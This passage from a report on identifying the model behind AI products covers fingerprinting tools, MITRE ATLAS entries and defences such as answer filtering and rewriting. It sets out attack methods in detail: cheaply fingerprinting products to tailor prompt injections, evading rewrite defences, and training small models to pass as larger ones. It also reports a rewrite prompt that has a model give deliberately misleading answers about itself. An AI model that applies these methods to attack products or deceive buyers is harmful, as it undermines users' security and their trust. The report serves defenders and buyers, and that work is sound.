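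None of these studies compared attackers who know the model with attackers who don't, giving both groups equal time on the same realistic products. Pasquini and colleagues write that tailored injections succeed significantly more often, but they rely on earlier work for this claim. The advantage is plausible, but its size is unknown without that comparison. The clearest benefit may be that attackers can avoid notice. At one success in 31 attempts, someone attacking Oakline's assistant directly would expect to need dozens of visible tries, and probably more, since people in the competition could see the agent's full conversation. An attacker who practises elsewhere might need very few tries on the assistant itself.

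### Model identification in MITRE ATLAS

Security teams already have a standard label for identifying a model's family, *Discover AI Model Family* (AML.T0014). It comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS places it in the Discovery stage, in which an attacker learns about a system before deciding how to act. The technique covers both reading a product's documentation and analysing a model's responses to carefully constructed inputs, the method LLMmap uses. According to the entry, knowing the family can help an attacker tailor the attack.

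MITRE's ATLAS also has entries for the steps before and after identifying the model. *AI-Enabled Product or Service* describes using a product to reach the model inside it. Logs or metadata may then reveal details about the model, as Cursor's network traffic did. *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* describes looking up published research and ready-made attacks once the attacker knows the model.

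AML.T0014 is in the catalogue because experts consider the technique worth planning for. Its inclusion isn't evidence of how often attackers use it or how much they gain. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to countermeasures through the files, processes and other objects that both involve. It lists no such objects for AML.T0014 yet.

Defenders can also use identification against attackers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to identify both the model behind an attacking AI agent and its harness, the software that lets the model use tools. The defender can't choose the model's input or read its text and sees only what the agent does to the system, so LLMmap's questions don't work here. A company that recognised the model would at least know which vendor to alert.

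### Replacing the answers that give a model away

The most direct defence is to stop telltale answers from reaching the user. In the test of defences mentioned earlier, Pasquini and colleagues used a filter that checks each answer instead of each question, because a tester can easily reword a banned question. When the filter finds a refusal phrase or the name of the model or its vendor, the application either returns the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that" or gives the question to a model drawn at random from the pool of 42 and returns that model's answer.

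Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Answers from a random model cut it further than a fixed sentence did, because they are evidence for the wrong model, while a fixed sentence only removes some evidence for the right one.

A fixed sentence would be easy for Oakline to add, and many products already use one. But it hides only the wording of refusals, because the assistant still declines the same questions equally often. A tester who counts refusals can therefore calculate the odds much as before. Substituting a random model changes the counts too, but it is dangerous because another model might explain how to make a poisonous gas after Oakline's model declines. The name check could annoy customers. If Oakline used a Google model, the check would block a good answer about paying with Google Pay.

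The defence also doesn't last, because LLMmap works about as well with questions that don't prompt refusals or self-descriptions. If a product maker suppressed more kinds of answer, the assistant might have to avoid saying whether climate change is real. No filter could reliably pick out the ordinary requests that LLMmap can use instead.

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defence can fully hide a model's identity while keeping the model useful. They contrast language models with operating systems, whose makers could in theory agree on the small details of network traffic that identify each system, since those details don't affect what the system does. The wording and content that identify a language model are what customers pay for.

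### Rewriting every answer

Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tried disguising every answer instead of replacing a few. A second model rewrites each answer before the user sees it, with instructions to keep the meaning and remove anything that could identify the first model. They tested this on nine small open models, which LLMmap had identified correctly in 178 of 180 tries without the disguise. For each test, they randomly picked one of the other eight as the rewriter.

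LLMmap still identified the original model between 24.4% and 47.4% of the time, depending on which of seven versions of the instructions was used. With the best version, the rewritten answers had an average similarity of 0.956 to the originals, where 1 means the same meaning.

Identifying the model in 24.4% of tests is still far better than guessing among dozens of models. If a tester ran 50 tests and got the true model about 12 times and every other model less often, they would still identify it. Kurian and colleagues warn of this. A tester could also retrain LLMmap on rewritten answers, which Kurian and colleagues did not try, or use a method that handles rephrasing better, such as the style classifier of Sun and colleagues.

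Rewriting also has drawbacks for honest customers. Every answer needs a second model call, which adds delay and expense. Rewriting also changes the exact wording, which matters for code, quotations and safety instructions. The similarity score measures this damage poorly, since a rewrite that dropped the "not" from "do not mix these products" might score almost as high as a correct one. Kurian and colleagues did not report checking the rewritten answers for factual errors. One version of their instructions told the second model to replace identifying details with "plausible, misleading alternatives", so a customer who asked about the model would get a deliberately false answer.

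### Sellers who disguise a weaker model

A dishonest seller has a different use for disguise. It wants buyers to identify the model confidently and wrongly. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, further trained small models to pass as larger ones. They assumed that the seller knows how the buyer's test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. These are the shares of tests in which the buyer's program accepted the small model as the larger one, before and after the extra training:

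| Small model posing as larger one | LLMmap | Style classifier | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

LLMmap accepted the disguised Gemma 2B slightly more often than the real Gemma 7B, which passed 92% of the time. The disguise didn't make the small model more capable. It scored 38% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59% for the real Gemma 7B. Simply having a model rewrite its answers in the larger one's style fooled LLMmap in only 0% to 40% of tests.

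Buyers can protect themselves somewhat by combining tests. LLMmap caught nearly all the models disguised as one from another family, which the style classifier almost always missed. All three tests missed many models disguised as another from the same family. The experiments covered only small open models from 2024, so it's uncertain how well the disguise would work for a seller imitating GPT-6 Sol.

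Zhang, Li and Wang defend the assumption of a well-informed seller with Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A buyer's test has to be public for others to trust it, so it can't depend on secrecy. By the same reasoning, Oakline would be unwise to rely on a defence that fails once somebody learns the model's name.

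### What concealment buys

An attacker can identify the model behind a product cheaply. The most accurate version of AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' program that asks about a product's own subject, sends the product six questions. The queries cost about 4.4 cents per product, including those to all the candidate models, so an attacker could survey 10,000 products for about $440. Filters would not help much. A filter for off-topic questions rejected three of the 54 opening questions that the program wrote for various services, and filters for jailbreaks and prompt injection flagged none in a similar set. When Li and colleagues tried the program on a public chatbot on Poe, a site that hosts many chatbots, it correctly identified GPT-4o mini from two questions.

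An attacker can also tolerate more uncertainty than a buyer can. AdaptPrint's top five guesses included the right model 92.1% of the time, and an attacker can prepare for all five. A list of five names is little use to a buyer who has to prove compliance with a rule.

Concealment does have some value. It may deter casual attackers who won't bother with a fingerprinting program. When researchers announce a flaw in a particular model, attackers can't simply search the web for every product that uses it. A product maker can also change models without notice, which makes earlier identifications out of date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptPrint becomes less reliable if a service sends questions to several models, although it sends questions in pairs on one topic, and both questions in a pair would often go to the same model.

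These measures delay attackers, perhaps usefully, but other defences do more. In the bank test by Alizadeh and colleagues, giving the agent only the tools it needed for each task cut successful attacks to 3.1%. Scanning incoming material for hidden instructions with a detector cut them to zero, as did repeating the user's request after every step. When they added 32 more tasks, no defence stopped every attack. Repeating the request became much less effective, and the detector made the agent noticeably less useful. Even so, the detector and the limit on tools kept successful attacks near zero, a much larger effect than the 1.6 points an attacker gained from knowing the model's name.

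In the prompt injection competition, robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so Oakline shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer. For a furniture shop, the most effective step is probably to avoid giving the assistant access to data worth stealing. If it can't read other customers' orders, no injected instruction can make it reveal them.

### Telling buyers and regulators in confidence

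Product makers have stronger commercial reasons than security reasons to keep their model secret. A company that has spent months testing models may not want to tell competitors which one it chose, and some customers will assume they could get the same thing for less from the model's vendor. Cursor's embarrassment over Kimi suggests that being found out can be worse than disclosing, but a small company whose supplier nobody cares about may never face that problem.

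Secrecy about the model most harms people with a legitimate need to know it. A hospital that buys an AI tool needs to find out whether a newly reported flaw affects it. A researcher who publishes results from a product has to say which model produced them, or nobody can repeat the work. A regulator might want to know how many banks would lose their help desks at once if one vendor's service failed. Fingerprinting can give them at best a probable answer, and they would have to repeat it after every update.

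Confidential disclosure would meet many of these needs. Oakline's supplier could put a written statement like the one described earlier into the contract and promise notice of any changes, and Oakline would agree not to publish the details. A regulator could receive the same information under its usual rules on business secrets. Competitors would receive no official disclosure, and attackers would still have to run their own tests.

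This arrangement has weaknesses. Secrets shared with hundreds of customers tend to leak, and a regulator's list of which model runs where would attract attackers, so the regulator should collect only what it will use. Buyers would also need to check the supplier's statement from time to time, perhaps through a right to inspect logs. Ordinary customers would never see the contract, so a product maker could publish the vendor's name for them and keep the exact version and filter settings private. That would help attackers a little, but mostly by revealing what they can already find out for a few cents.
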